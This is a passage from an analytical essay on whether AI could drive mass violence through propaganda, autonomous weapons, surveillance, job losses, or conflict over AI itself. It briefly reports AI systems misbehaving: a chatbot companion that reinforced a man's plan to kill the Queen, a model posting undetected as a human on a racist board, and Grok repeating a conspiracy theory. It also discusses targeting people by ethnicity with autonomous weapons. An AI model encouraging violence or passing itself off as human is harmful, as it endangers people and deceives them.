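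None of these experiments measured ethnic hatred or willingness to take part in violence, and it would be unethical to try to produce either, so we can only guess how far the results apply to ethnic conflict. Joining an attack on neighbours is dangerous and repugnant to most people, while donating is legal, takes a minute and meets with most people's approval. People in an experiment have also agreed to hear an argument out, whereas a propagandist has to find an audience first. RTLM attracted listeners partly with popular music and gossip.

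The same ability can reduce hostility. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello and colleagues (2024) had a chatbot argue with Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is encouraging because ethnic propaganda often includes conspiracy theories, such as the one Grok repeated about South Africa. But people frightened of their neighbours may not volunteer for such a conversation.

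Outside the laboratory, the evidence consists of scattered cases. Baele, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describes extremists' use of the technology so far as "sporadic and disjointed". The nearest thing to a field trial came in 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, an AI developer, trained a language model on three years of posts from a notoriously racist message board and had it post there. It published tens of thousands of posts, and the regular users took a long time to realise they came from a machine. They kept chatting, with many more replies that reinforced their views. This shows that AI can imitate extremists well enough to fool them. But most of the audience already held such views, and nobody measured whether they became more violent.

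Another of Baele's cases did involve an attempt at violence. Jaswant Singh Chail set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II on Christmas Day 2021, after intense conversations with a chatbot companion that helped strengthen his resolve. Its makers had designed it to go along with its user, who in this case intended murder, but not to incite anyone. Such cases could become more common as more people confide in chatbots, but Chail acted alone. An ethnic massacre requires many people to act together, and in Rwanda someone they knew usually recruited them.

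Baele and Just Security both stress that AI makes propaganda cheaper, since extremists need fewer staff and no translators. This could matter most to small movements that could never afford a radio station.

### Why most neighbouring groups don't fight

Violence between neighbouring ethnic groups in Africa was rare in the decades after independence, although studies of Rwanda and Bosnia can give the impression that ethnic groups are always close to war. James Fearon and David Laitin's *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996) compared the number of violent conflicts between pairs of neighbouring groups with the number that could have occurred, and found that only about five pairs in 10,000 fought in an average year. Many of these groups had grievances and ambitious politicians, and heard plenty of abuse about each other, so a theory that explains violence by such common conditions predicts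 far more of it than there is.

Fearon and Laitin suggest two reasons for the peace. People fear that a quarrel between two individuals will turn into a feud between their groups, so they are careful. Groups also often police their own members. Suppose a young man from one group robs a trader from another. The trader's relatives may not know who did it, but the young man's community probably does. If its elders punish him, the trader's group has no need to take revenge on the whole community. This arrangement benefits both groups and can work even where the state is weak.

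A serious objection to the incitement argument is that messages have to overcome both each listener's reluctance to kill and opposition from elders, employers and relatives who have an interest in keeping the peace. This helps to explain why hateful posts so rarely lead to massacres. But in Rwanda, the people who might have restrained the killers were in danger themselves, because the authorities ordered ordinary Hutu to join in and militias killed Hutu who opposed the genocide.

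AI might weaken such policing through fabricated videos of crimes. Elders can't hand over the culprit in such a video, because there isn't one. If the other group believes the video, the elders' denial will look like a refusal to punish a guilty man. Rumours have always caused this problem, however, and communities that have dealt with rumours may learn to deal with fake videos.

The usual reply to the base-rate objection is that a small increase in the rate of a rare event can still cause many deaths if it applies across the whole world. A calculation with invented numbers can illustrate the size of this effect, though it is not a forecast.

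Suppose the world has 10,000 pairs of neighbouring groups and each pair has the African risk of conflict, five in 10,000 per year. That gives five conflicts a year, or 50 in a decade. If one of the 50 is on the scale of Rwanda and kills 500,000 people, and the other 49 kill 1,000 each, the total is 549,000 deaths per decade. If AI made every kind of conflict a tenth more frequent, we would expect about 55,000 more deaths per decade. About 50,000 of these would come from the one-in-ten chance of another conflict on the scale of Rwanda.

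So the reply is right that a change too small for most studies to detect could be well worth preventing. But 55,000 deaths over a decade is far below the several million that Chin suggests as the threshold for a catastrophe. To add three million deaths, AI would have to make such conflicts about six and a half times as frequent, or much deadlier. None of the media studies found an effect near that size on whether conflicts start. Even the 10% figure from Rwanda refers to participation in a genocide that was already under way.

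The calculation leaves out the possibility of many conflicts starting together. A single change to a popular chatbot, like the one to Grok's instructions, could worsen tensions in dozens of places in the same month. Peacekeepers and mediators could attend to only a few, so conflicts might last longer and spread further than if they had started at different times. No experiment so far indicates how likely this is.

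## Could AI weapons and surveillance make ethnic killing easier?

Propaganda leads to a massacre only if it persuades people to kill. Weapons that choose their own targets might make much of that persuasion unnecessary, because their owner would need far fewer people to do the killing. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, which AI and robotics researchers released in July 2015, called for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". More than 34,000 people have signed it. The researchers expected such weapons to reach "warlords wishing to perpetrate ethnic cleansing", and thought them ideal for "selectively killing a particular ethnic group".

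The signatories define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so a drone whose pilot makes every targeting decision doesn't count. Their reasoning is mostly about cost. Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't require expensive materials that are hard to get. The signatories therefore argue that once one major power develops them, the others will follow, all of them will mass-produce the weapons, and these "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" will eventually reach the black market. The letter gives no figures for any of this and offers no argument for its claim about ethnic killing.

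### The scaling argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the letter, has since made the argument in more detail, including in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. A soldier with a rifle, or a pilot steering a drone, can attack only a few people at a time, so killing a thousand times as many takes roughly a thousand times as many killers. A weapon that finds and attacks people by itself needs no supervision after launch, so one person can launch as many as they can afford. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell calls this "scalable death" and compares it to a search engine, which can answer a thousand times as many queries if its owner buys a thousand times as many computers.

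In the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Russell also said that one of these weapons might cost as little as a landmine, about £6, and that an attacker could choose victims by ethnicity, gender or age. Unlike a nuclear bomb, a swarm would leave the city standing, which matters to an attacker who wants a group's land. The killing could also grow from ten victims to a hundred thousand without crossing a clear threshold at which other countries would feel bound to step in.

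In Rwanda, by contrast, around half a million people took part in the genocide, judging by the court records Yanagizawa-Drott used. Somebody had to recruit them, and each could in principle have refused. If Russell is right, a few technicians with enough money could do similar harm.

The price is the least reliable part of this claim. The small piloted drones common in Ukraine cost several hundred dollars each, so a hundred thousand would cost tens of millions of dollars, which most governments could afford but few militias could.

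### Have killers ever been scarce?

Genocides have seldom failed for lack of people to carry them out. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen, many of them middle-aged. Before their first massacre, in the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942, their commander offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen accepted at once, and the battalion shot some 1,500 Jews that day. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022), which cites Browning, adds that AI is as susceptible to racial bias as any group of soldiers. If ordinary people will kill when asked, replacing them with machines would rarely remove an obstacle to genocide.

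The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) goes further and argues that critics of autonomous weapons idealise human soldiers, whose fear, anger and prejudice distort their judgment in combat. He expects machines to obey the laws of war better than people do. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now studies military technology, gives an opposing example in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*. The laws of war would have allowed his team to shoot a young girl as an enemy combatant, but none of them considered it. He thinks a robot that followed the rules would have fired.

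Heller may be right about armies that want to obey the law. But a government that intends to kill a minority would instruct its weapons to do so, and their reliability would then make things worse. Amnesty International objects that such weapons "cannot … refuse an illegal order". *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes this objection but points out that a weapon that could refuse orders would be less under the human control that governments promise.

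There is also a good reply to the historical objection. Killing has put a strain on even willing killers, and the organisers of some past genocides wanted to make it easier for them. Many of Browning's policemen got drunk after the shootings, and historians generally think the strain on the shooters was one reason the SS turned to gas. In *Crimes of dispassion*, Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz compare autonomous weapons with past genocides in which officials sorted people into categories and spread responsibility so widely that few felt it.

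Rwanda's government could call on an army, local officials and militias. A weapon that needs no recruits would be much more useful to a warlord without a state, or to a ruler whose soldiers might refuse to kill. Such weapons would also weaken the policing within groups that Fearon and Laitin describe, since elders may be unable to control a distant buyer of drones. Autonomous weapons would therefore probably do more to widen the range of people able to commit a massacre than to increase the number a determined government could kill.

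### Telling one group from another

Selecting victims by ethnicity would often be difficult using a camera alone. Serbs, Croats and Bosniaks look alike. In Rwanda, killers at roadblocks relied on identity cards that stated each person's ethnicity, and sometimes killed Hutu whom they mistook for Tutsi. Software that classifies people by their faces also makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs misjudged the sex of up to 35% of darker-skinned women but under 1% of lighter-skinned men. Such programs have improved since, but ethnicity is often harder to judge than sex.

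Even a fairly accurate system would kill many people by mistake if the targeted group were small. Suppose a city has a million inhabitants, of whom 50,000 belong to a minority, and software classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would pick out 45,000 members of the minority and 95,000 other people, so about two thirds of the victims would not belong to the minority, and many of them might be from the attackers' own group. That should deter a politician who claims to be protecting the majority, but, as Crikey observes, attackers who put little value on innocent lives may not care much about accuracy.

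Knowing in advance who people are and where they live is a more reliable way to target an ethnic group than reading faces. During the Second World War, about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about a quarter in France, and historians often cite the thorough Dutch population registers as one of several reasons for the difference. Surveillance, which already exists, might thus contribute more to ethnic killing than face-reading weapons would.

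### Surveillance in Xinjiang

The best-documented case is Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people, live. The authorities there run a predictive policing system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' visits and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that officials used with the system and found that it directed them towards people who used unusual amounts of electricity or avoided their own front door, neither of which is a crime (*China's Algorithms of Repression*, 2019).

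According to an official bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government calls education and training. Former detainees describe the facilities as prison camps.

Some Chinese police have also tried to recognise Uyghurs by face. The New York Times reported in 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had run software that checked 500,000 times in one month whether people were Uyghur. In 2020 the surveillance research group IPVM found a Huawei document recording that a face-recognition system had passed a test of a "Uyghur alert", which could notify police when a camera identified someone as Uyghur. Huawei said this was only a test. Neither report shows how often these systems identified Uyghurs correctly.

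The UN human rights office said in 2022 that China's treatment of the Uyghurs may amount to crimes against humanity. China denies this and describes its policy as counter-terrorism. The evidence is of mass detention, not mass killing. But a government that decided to kill a minority could use the same records, and people would have trouble hiding from it.

Xinjiang doesn't fit the scaling argument well. The authorities advertised tens of thousands of new police jobs while building the surveillance system, because people still had to arrest the suspects the software flagged and guard the camps.

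### "Slaughterbots" and its critics

In 2017, Russell helped make a short film, *Slaughterbots*, because he wanted the public to stop picturing autonomous weapons as the robots of the *Terminator* films. In the film, an arms executive demonstrates a tiny drone that recognises its target's face, and unidentified attackers then use such drones to kill politicians and students.

Scharre dismissed the film as "very much science fiction" in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that the technology was feasible. But he said the plot also assumes that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works, that governments can't keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise huge coordinated attacks (quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots*, 2018). He thought these assumptions ranged from questionable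 to "completely fanciful", and said chicken wire could stop the film's drones.

*The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) excerpts a reply by Russell and three co-authors, who argued that terrorists wouldn't need to be good organisers because a small number of people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of AI weapons. They also pointed out that factories were already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small attack drone. But a soldier controls the Switchblade, so the example is weaker than it sounds.

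Scharre's argument about supply has held up only in part. Ukraine says its manufacturers made over two million drones in 2024, so mass production of small lethal drones is no longer fanciful, although most of these have human pilots and none is as small as those in the film. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms, told the Future of Life Institute that smaller powers and armed groups would struggle to get complex swarms, and noted that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had failed to make biological weapons despite its wealth. Russell replied that several companies already advertise autonomous weapons, while none sells biological ones. But he told the House of Lords committee that a group converting civilian drones by hand would gain nothing from autonomy, since human pilots would do better. Russell's argument therefore depends on factories making autonomous weapons in very large numbers.

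The Ukrainian city of Kherson has hung nets over its streets as a defence against drones, much as Scharre suggested, but Russian drones have still killed civilians there. A UN commission of inquiry counted almost 150 deaths in the area by May 2025, and concluded that the attacks were deliberate and amounted to crimes against humanity. Weaver, a security researcher who also develops drones, calls defence a hard research problem that governments need to start on early. A persecuted minority usually has no air defence, and its own government may be the attacker. Scharre was mostly answering a story about terrorists striking well-defended countries, so his reply gives little reason to think that people like the Rohingya could be protected.

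Others think the film distracts from how armies actually use AI. Scott, in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, complains that the BBC presented Russell, a campaigner, as a neutral expert. Scott expects Western forces to use AI more for supplies and information than for killer swarms, but concedes that other states and armed groups may be less scrupulous. A sceptic in an online discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* said that nobody seemed to be developing such drones openly three years after the film, which suggested that they were neither easy to make nor very useful.

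### Drones in the wars of 2024 to 2026

Nine years after the film, activists say that armed drones have chosen and struck targets by themselves in a few instances but that there has been no widespread rollout, according to the Associated Press in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A more precise account is difficult because public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a given strike, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

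It is disputed whether Turkish Kargu drones attacked people autonomously in Libya in 2020. UN experts reported in 2021 that the drones had "hunted down" retreating fighters, and Russell took this as an autonomous attack. Turkey's ambassador later denied that the Kargu had ever been autonomous. Russell had kept copies of advertisements in which the manufacturer promised autonomous hits on human targets, but they don't prove that the drones attacked autonomously in Libya.

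In the best-documented form of drone autonomy in Ukraine, a pilot picks the target and software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the connection. Somebody still chooses each victim, so this doesn't remove the need for willing killers.

The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that the Israeli army had used an AI program called Lavender to suggest targets in Gaza. According to +972, the program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The army denied using AI to identify militants. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) rightly warns against confusing such programs with autonomous weapons. But if +972's account is accurate, software can greatly speed up the choice of whom to kill while people still approve and carry out the strikes.

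The war in Sudan is the closest of these to the scenario in the open letter, because the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, have killed large numbers of people from non-Arab communities. The group has drones, but it evidently also had enough men willing to kill. When it took the city of El Fasher in October 2025, its fighters shot unarmed people at close range and filmed themselves doing it.

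### The treaty talks

On 21 November 2026, a UN-backed conference in Geneva ended without a decision to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Instead, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines and blinding lasers, gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The group had agreed on possible elements in September.

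About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In an October vote at the UN General Assembly, 163 states voted to call for negotiations, five voted against and nine, including China, abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

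A promise not to use these weapons would hardly restrain a government ready to commit genocide, which is already illegal. A treaty would do more good if it kept the weapons off the market. Russell concedes that nobody can stop the software from spreading, so he wants a ban on the physical weapons, whose mass production would be hard to hide. As a fallback, he suggests banning only small anti-personnel weapons, on the model of an 1868 declaration against small exploding bullets. The major powers could then keep their autonomous submarines and tanks, which are less useful for hunting down civilians. In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, Trager instead proposes a non-proliferation agreement, because the major powers won't give up weapons they consider important.

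Either compromise would do more to address ethnic killing by militias than by a major power. Some observers would prefer that willing states negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Governments produced the 1997 landmine treaty that way, without the United States, Russia or China, and the trade in mines still shrank. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from that treaty, however. None of these proposals would cover a police database like the one in Xinjiang, because they all deal with weapons.

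## Could job losses from AI break social order?

The argument that job losses could break social order has four steps. First, AI takes over work faster than people can find other jobs. Income then shifts from workers to the owners of AI and other capital, and workers lose bargaining power because employers no longer need them. Governments collect less tax from wages, or stop caring about the consent of citizens whose work they don't need. Finally, people revolt on a scale that the police, courts and welfare offices can't handle.

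Each step could happen without the next. A country with high unemployment can still pay generous benefits, and a government can neglect its people without provoking unrest. The two best-known versions of the argument present the early steps as much more certain than the revolt.

### How the work could disappear

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to replace office workers from the bottom of a company upwards. A firm first stops hiring school-leavers and graduates, because software does their simple tasks more cheaply. Dismissing existing staff looks bad, so the firm waits for a recession or a poor quarter to justify it. As the software improves, the firm replaces middle managers and then senior ones in the same way. Firms that refuse to automate lose business to those that do.

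Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly expects AI to displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He makes this prediction in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay dated 26 January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*).

Amodei warns that AI could cause mass unemployment, even though people have always found other work in the past. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and their descendants moved to factories and then offices. Amodei thinks AI is different because it improves so quickly and can do so many kinds of mental work. A graduate who can't find a job in finance could once have tried consulting or law, but AI may take the entry-level jobs in all three at once. It may also be good at whatever new jobs the economy creates. Amodei sells this technology,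 so he may overrate it, although a warning of mass unemployment seems unlikely to help him sell it.

### Would people revolt?

Drago and Laine compare a future AI economy to an oil-dependent one. A government that taxes its citizens' earnings has a reason to build schools and keep people healthy, and a government funded by oil lacks that reason. Drago and Laine expect tax revenue to shift from workers to AI companies rather than disappear. This would be a large change, because in 2022 corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

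Oil-rich governments don't always neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats share the money when they fear a revolt.

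Drago and Laine doubt that this fear will last. They expect governments with advanced AI to spot nearly every serious threat, and armed drones to make uprisings hopeless. They therefore predict entrenched authoritarianism rather than a state that falls to rioters. Such a government might still let its people go hungry. It would then lose some of the functions whose loss defines a collapse, even while it kept order. But it would first have to automate most of its police and army, since the surveillance system in Xinjiang still needed tens of thousands of new police.

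Amodei worries that wealth could become concentrated enough to "break society", and that democracy may stop working once the economy no longer needs most people. He mentions civil unrest only briefly, as a condition under which humanity might have to face the other dangers of AI, so in his account it is a risk factor rather than a catastrophe in its own right. Jamie Dimon's warning about civil unrest comes closer to the argument that job losses could break social order, but he didn't say that unrest would bring down a government.

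### The machine-breakers

England has had two waves of violence against labour-saving machines. One came between 1811 and 1816, when the Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and the North, smashed knitting frames and other machines that threatened their wages. They also murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent some 12,000 soldiers, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

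The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 were larger, and economists have studied them more closely. The rioters, who took their name from an imaginary "Captain Swing", were farm labourers and village craftsmen. Many objected to threshing machines, which separate grain from chaff. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. Rioters burned barns, looted, attacked officials and broke machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties.

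In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for mentions of threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without.

Machines and riots could be correlated for other reasons, and farmers may have avoided buying a machine where labourers were already angry. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to isolate the machines' effect. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to how angry their labourers were. They estimated that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simpler analysis.

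The higher figure looks implausibly large, given that the average parish had only 0.3 riots, probably because the records miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertisements that mentioned one. If there were about nine real machines for each recorded one, the effect is roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is easier to believe.

The unrest had other causes besides machines. The harvest had been poor, landowners had enclosed common land where labourers used to graze animals, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Voth told the American Economic Association that unrest is like a wildfire, in that someone will always throw a match but "the forest has to be dry".

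The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, probably because labourers there could leave for other work. This result is more tentative. If Amodei is right that AI will also do the jobs people would otherwise move to, workers displaced by AI will not have that option. Caprettini and Voth add that more recent technologies replaced workers gradually and in small parts of the labour force, which may be why such riots have been rare since.

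Neither wave came close to bringing down the state. The army suppressed the Swing riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences, of which 19 were carried out. Parliament widened the right to vote in 1832, partly because its members feared worse unrest. An earlier version of the Swing study *Rage Against the Machines* found that farmers in the riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterwards, but the published article omits this finding. If that is right, the riots slowed the change that had caused them.

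### Robots, budget cuts and the ballot box

Workers who lose out to machines today are more likely to vote for a radical party than to riot, and an angry vote is a sign that they still expect something from their institutions. Frey, Berger and Chen estimated in 2018 that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 if the use of industrial robots had not grown in the years before the election. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found in 2021 that western Europeans whose jobs were more vulnerable to robots gave more support to the radical right. The American estimate is fragile because the margins in those states were tiny, but both studies found effects in the same direction.

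Cuts to public spending seem more dangerous to social order than automation itself. Ponticelli and Voth compared European countries from 1919 to 2008 and found that riots, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions became more common after budget cuts. Recessions alone did not explain the pattern. This suggests that a government whose tax revenue from wages is falling would be unwise to cut benefits to balance its budget.

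Very high unemployment doesn't usually destroy a state. About a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in the United States in 1933 and in Greece and Spain in 2013. Greece had violent protests and all three countries had political upheaval, but their governments kept collecting taxes and running courts. The Arab uprisings of 2011 are stronger evidence that unemployment can help break a state. Unemployment among young people, including graduates, was one of the main grievances, and state authority broke down across much of Libya, Syria and Yemen. But repression, corruption and foreign intervention were also major causes of the breakdown, and the unemployment wasn't due to automation.

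Germany in the early 1930s is the most worrying case. About six million people were out of work by early 1932, and Galofré-Vilà and colleagues link harsher austerity to more votes for the Nazis. The unemployed tended to vote Communist, while the Nazis did better among shopkeepers, farmers and others who still had something to lose. The state survived the fall of democracy, and its working railways and population records later helped the Nazis murder millions. Job losses could therefore contribute to a catastrophe without societal collapse if they help bring a murderous party to power. The United States had similar unemployment but elected Franklin Roosevelt, so high unemployment does not make this outcome inevitable.

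### When losses follow ethnic lines

When poverty affects everyone, nobody has a particular reason to attack another ethnic group. Political scientists therefore distinguish inequality between individuals from horizontal inequality, which is inequality between ethnic or other identity groups. Two countries can have the same number of rich and poor people even if most of the poor in one of them belong to a single minority.

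Earlier statistical studies found no link between civil war and income inequality among individuals, and several well-known scholars concluded that grievances explain little. In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011) argued that these studies should have measured inequality between ethnic groups instead. They combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local economic output in 1990 to estimate each group's income per person. They checked which groups had members who started fighting their government between 1991 and 2005. The data contain 6,438 observations, each covering one group in one year, and 52 outbreaks of conflict.

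Their main measure is [log(*g*/*G*)]², where *g* is the group's income per person and *G* is the country's average. It is zero for a group at the average and rises the further the group is above or below it. Their estimates for groups of at least 500,000 people imply that a group with half or twice the average income has about 2.3 times the odds of conflict of an otherwise similar group at the average, and a group with a third or three times the average income has about eight times the odds. Exclusion from national government roughly triples the odds, whatever the group's income.

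Rich groups fight too. They often resent paying for poorer regions and would rather leave. In Yugoslavia, Croats and Slovenes were among the richest peoples and Kosovo's Albanians among the poorest, and all three ended up in armed conflict with Belgrade.

These numbers are rough because there were so few outbreaks. The income data are also poor for some countries, including Myanmar. The effect appeared only for conflicts over territory, not for conflicts over control of the central government. *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2014) again argues that the usual measures of individual inequality and ethnic diversity miss what matters. Neither article tests what happens when a group's income suddenly changes, which is what AI would cause. The 2011 study assumes that the gaps between groups barely changed for 15 years.

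It is uncertain whether AI would widen these gaps. In 2023 the Pew Research Center estimated that 24% of Asian and 20% of White workers in the United States had jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% of Black and 13% of Hispanic workers. So office automation might at first narrow the gap between White and Black incomes. But AI can make exposed workers more productive rather than replacing them, and the pattern could reverse once robots improve. American racial groups also mostly live in the same cities, whereas the territorial conflicts in Cederman and colleagues' data involve groups with a region they could claim.

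The risk is probably higher in countries where one ethnic group dominates office work or lives around the main technology centres, because AI could quickly impoverish that group, or enrich it while the others fall behind. A government might also pay compensation mainly to its own supporters, which would add political exclusion to economic loss. This is speculation, since no study has yet traced ethnic violence to AI job losses. An AI boom could also make poor countries more peaceful if it reached them, since in the same estimates, doubling a country's income per person cuts the odds of conflict by about 45%.

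### The labour market in late 2026

Mass unemployment from AI had not arrived by the autumn of 2026. The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The first version of their paper, a year earlier, put the gap at 13%. But the new paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and the gap doesn't mean that 19% of these young people are unemployed, because some will have found work in jobs that AI affects less.

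This fits the start of Drago and Laine's account, in which companies stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone. It also fits more ordinary explanations, such as technology firms overhiring during the pandemic. In September 2026, Wu reported contrary findings on recent graduates. Both results could be right, because graduates work in many occupations and can do reasonably well on average while openings for some jobs, such as junior programmer, disappear.

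None of this resembles the loss of half a winter's income that English farm labourers suffered. Amodei's forecast covers up to five years, and he wrote in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, so the lack of disruption in the labour market so far doesn't refute it.

### Could governments prevent the later steps?

If AI makes a country much richer, its government could afford to compensate the people who lose their jobs. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. It then grows by 10% a year for five years, the low end of what Amodei thinks possible, and reaches 161. If total wages halve to 30 over the same period, owners get 131. Replacing all the lost wages would take 23% of the owners' income and still leave them with two and a half times what they had before. Without any growth, the same payment would take 43% of their income,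 and they would fight it much harder.

Norway's oil fund, worth more than $300,000 per citizen, shows that a government can share a windfall. But Drago and Laine point out that Norway was already a stable democracy with capable officials when it found oil, and that most countries became less democratic after such discoveries. They also fear that a country that taxes AI to support its people will fall behind rivals that don't. Amodei favours progressive taxation, and warns billionaires that if they oppose a well-designed tax they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

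Slow adoption would help as well. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could delay automation. Even if delay will "merely buy us time", as Amodei replies, that time would be useful. If automation took 30 years instead of five, many workers would retire before a machine replaced them, and governments could change their tax systems without having to do so in an emergency.

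These remedies work best in countries that have both the displaced workers and the companies that profit. The Philippines employs well over a million people in call centres and other outsourced office work. If American software replaced them, most of the profits would go to companies that the Philippine government can't easily tax. The government's revenue from wage taxes would fall just when more people needed help, and it might have to choose between heavy borrowing and the kind of budget cuts that have often led to unrest.

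## Could people fight each other over AI itself?

People who riot over lost wages may stop if a government replaces the money. It would be harder to buy off people who think that AI will kill their children, or that switching it off is murder. Some writers therefore fear a conflict over whether anyone should build AI, who gains from it, and whether it deserves rights.

### The artilect war

The best-known version of this scenario comes from the computer scientist Hugo de Garis's book *The Artilect War* (2005), which he later summarised in a paper with the same title. He had already raised the subject in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). An "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is a machine of godlike intelligence. De Garis expects humanity to split into "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. A smaller camp, the "Cyborgs", would add artilect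 parts to their own brains, and the Terrans would treat them as enemies too. He predicts a war late this century that kills billions of people.

He argues that engineers will one day build machines with trillions of trillions of times the computing power of a brain, and that nobody can be certain such machines would let humans live. A Terran would therefore think it right to kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. The Terrans couldn't wait, because humans would have no chance against artilects once they existed. But the Cosmists would see the attack coming and arm themselves, so a first strike would start a war.

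The most convincing part of the argument is the logic of striking first. It is Posen's security dilemma with a deadline, and some people already apply it to states. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks an international ban on training powerful AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect great powers to sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems close to giving that rival dominance. Governments seem more likely to fight a war over AI than two schools of philosophy do, because governments already have armies.

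De Garis got the details of his hardware forecast wrong. He expected computers to store one bit per atom by about 2020, but IBM researchers have done this only in a laboratory. The error hardly weakens his argument, because people would fight over what they believed AI was about to become.

His estimate of the death toll is much weaker. He extends a graph of major wars, with 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. His arithmetic is correct, since deaths rose about 75-fold in the 130 years to 1945 and another 75-fold rise would give 5.6 billion by 2075. But three wars are too few to establish a trend. The graph leaves out China's Taiping Rebellion, which killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. A nuclear war could kill billions,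 but that depends on warheads rather than on the death tolls of past wars.

De Garis also relies on votes at his own lectures, where audiences split roughly evenly between Cosmists and Terrans. But people who attend a talk on godlike machines aren't typical of the public. In a 2023 survey of American adults by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. De Garis thinks an even split will make the conflict more bitter. Yet he noticed that most of his listeners, like him, were torn between the two views, and people who are torn are unlikely to kill for either side.

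The weakest premise is that people who share an opinion will form an army. De Garis's 2001 draft of *The Artilect War* tries to support it with a story. After a series of AI incidents, governments ban further development. The Cosmists go underground and eventually found a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company, where they build artilects and weapons. When the Terrans find out, each side threatens to destroy the other. De Garis admits that this is speculation. He sends the Cosmists into space because on Earth their enemies could easily infiltrate or bomb them, so even in his story the war requires territory and weapons.

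### Jedlička's "social singularity"

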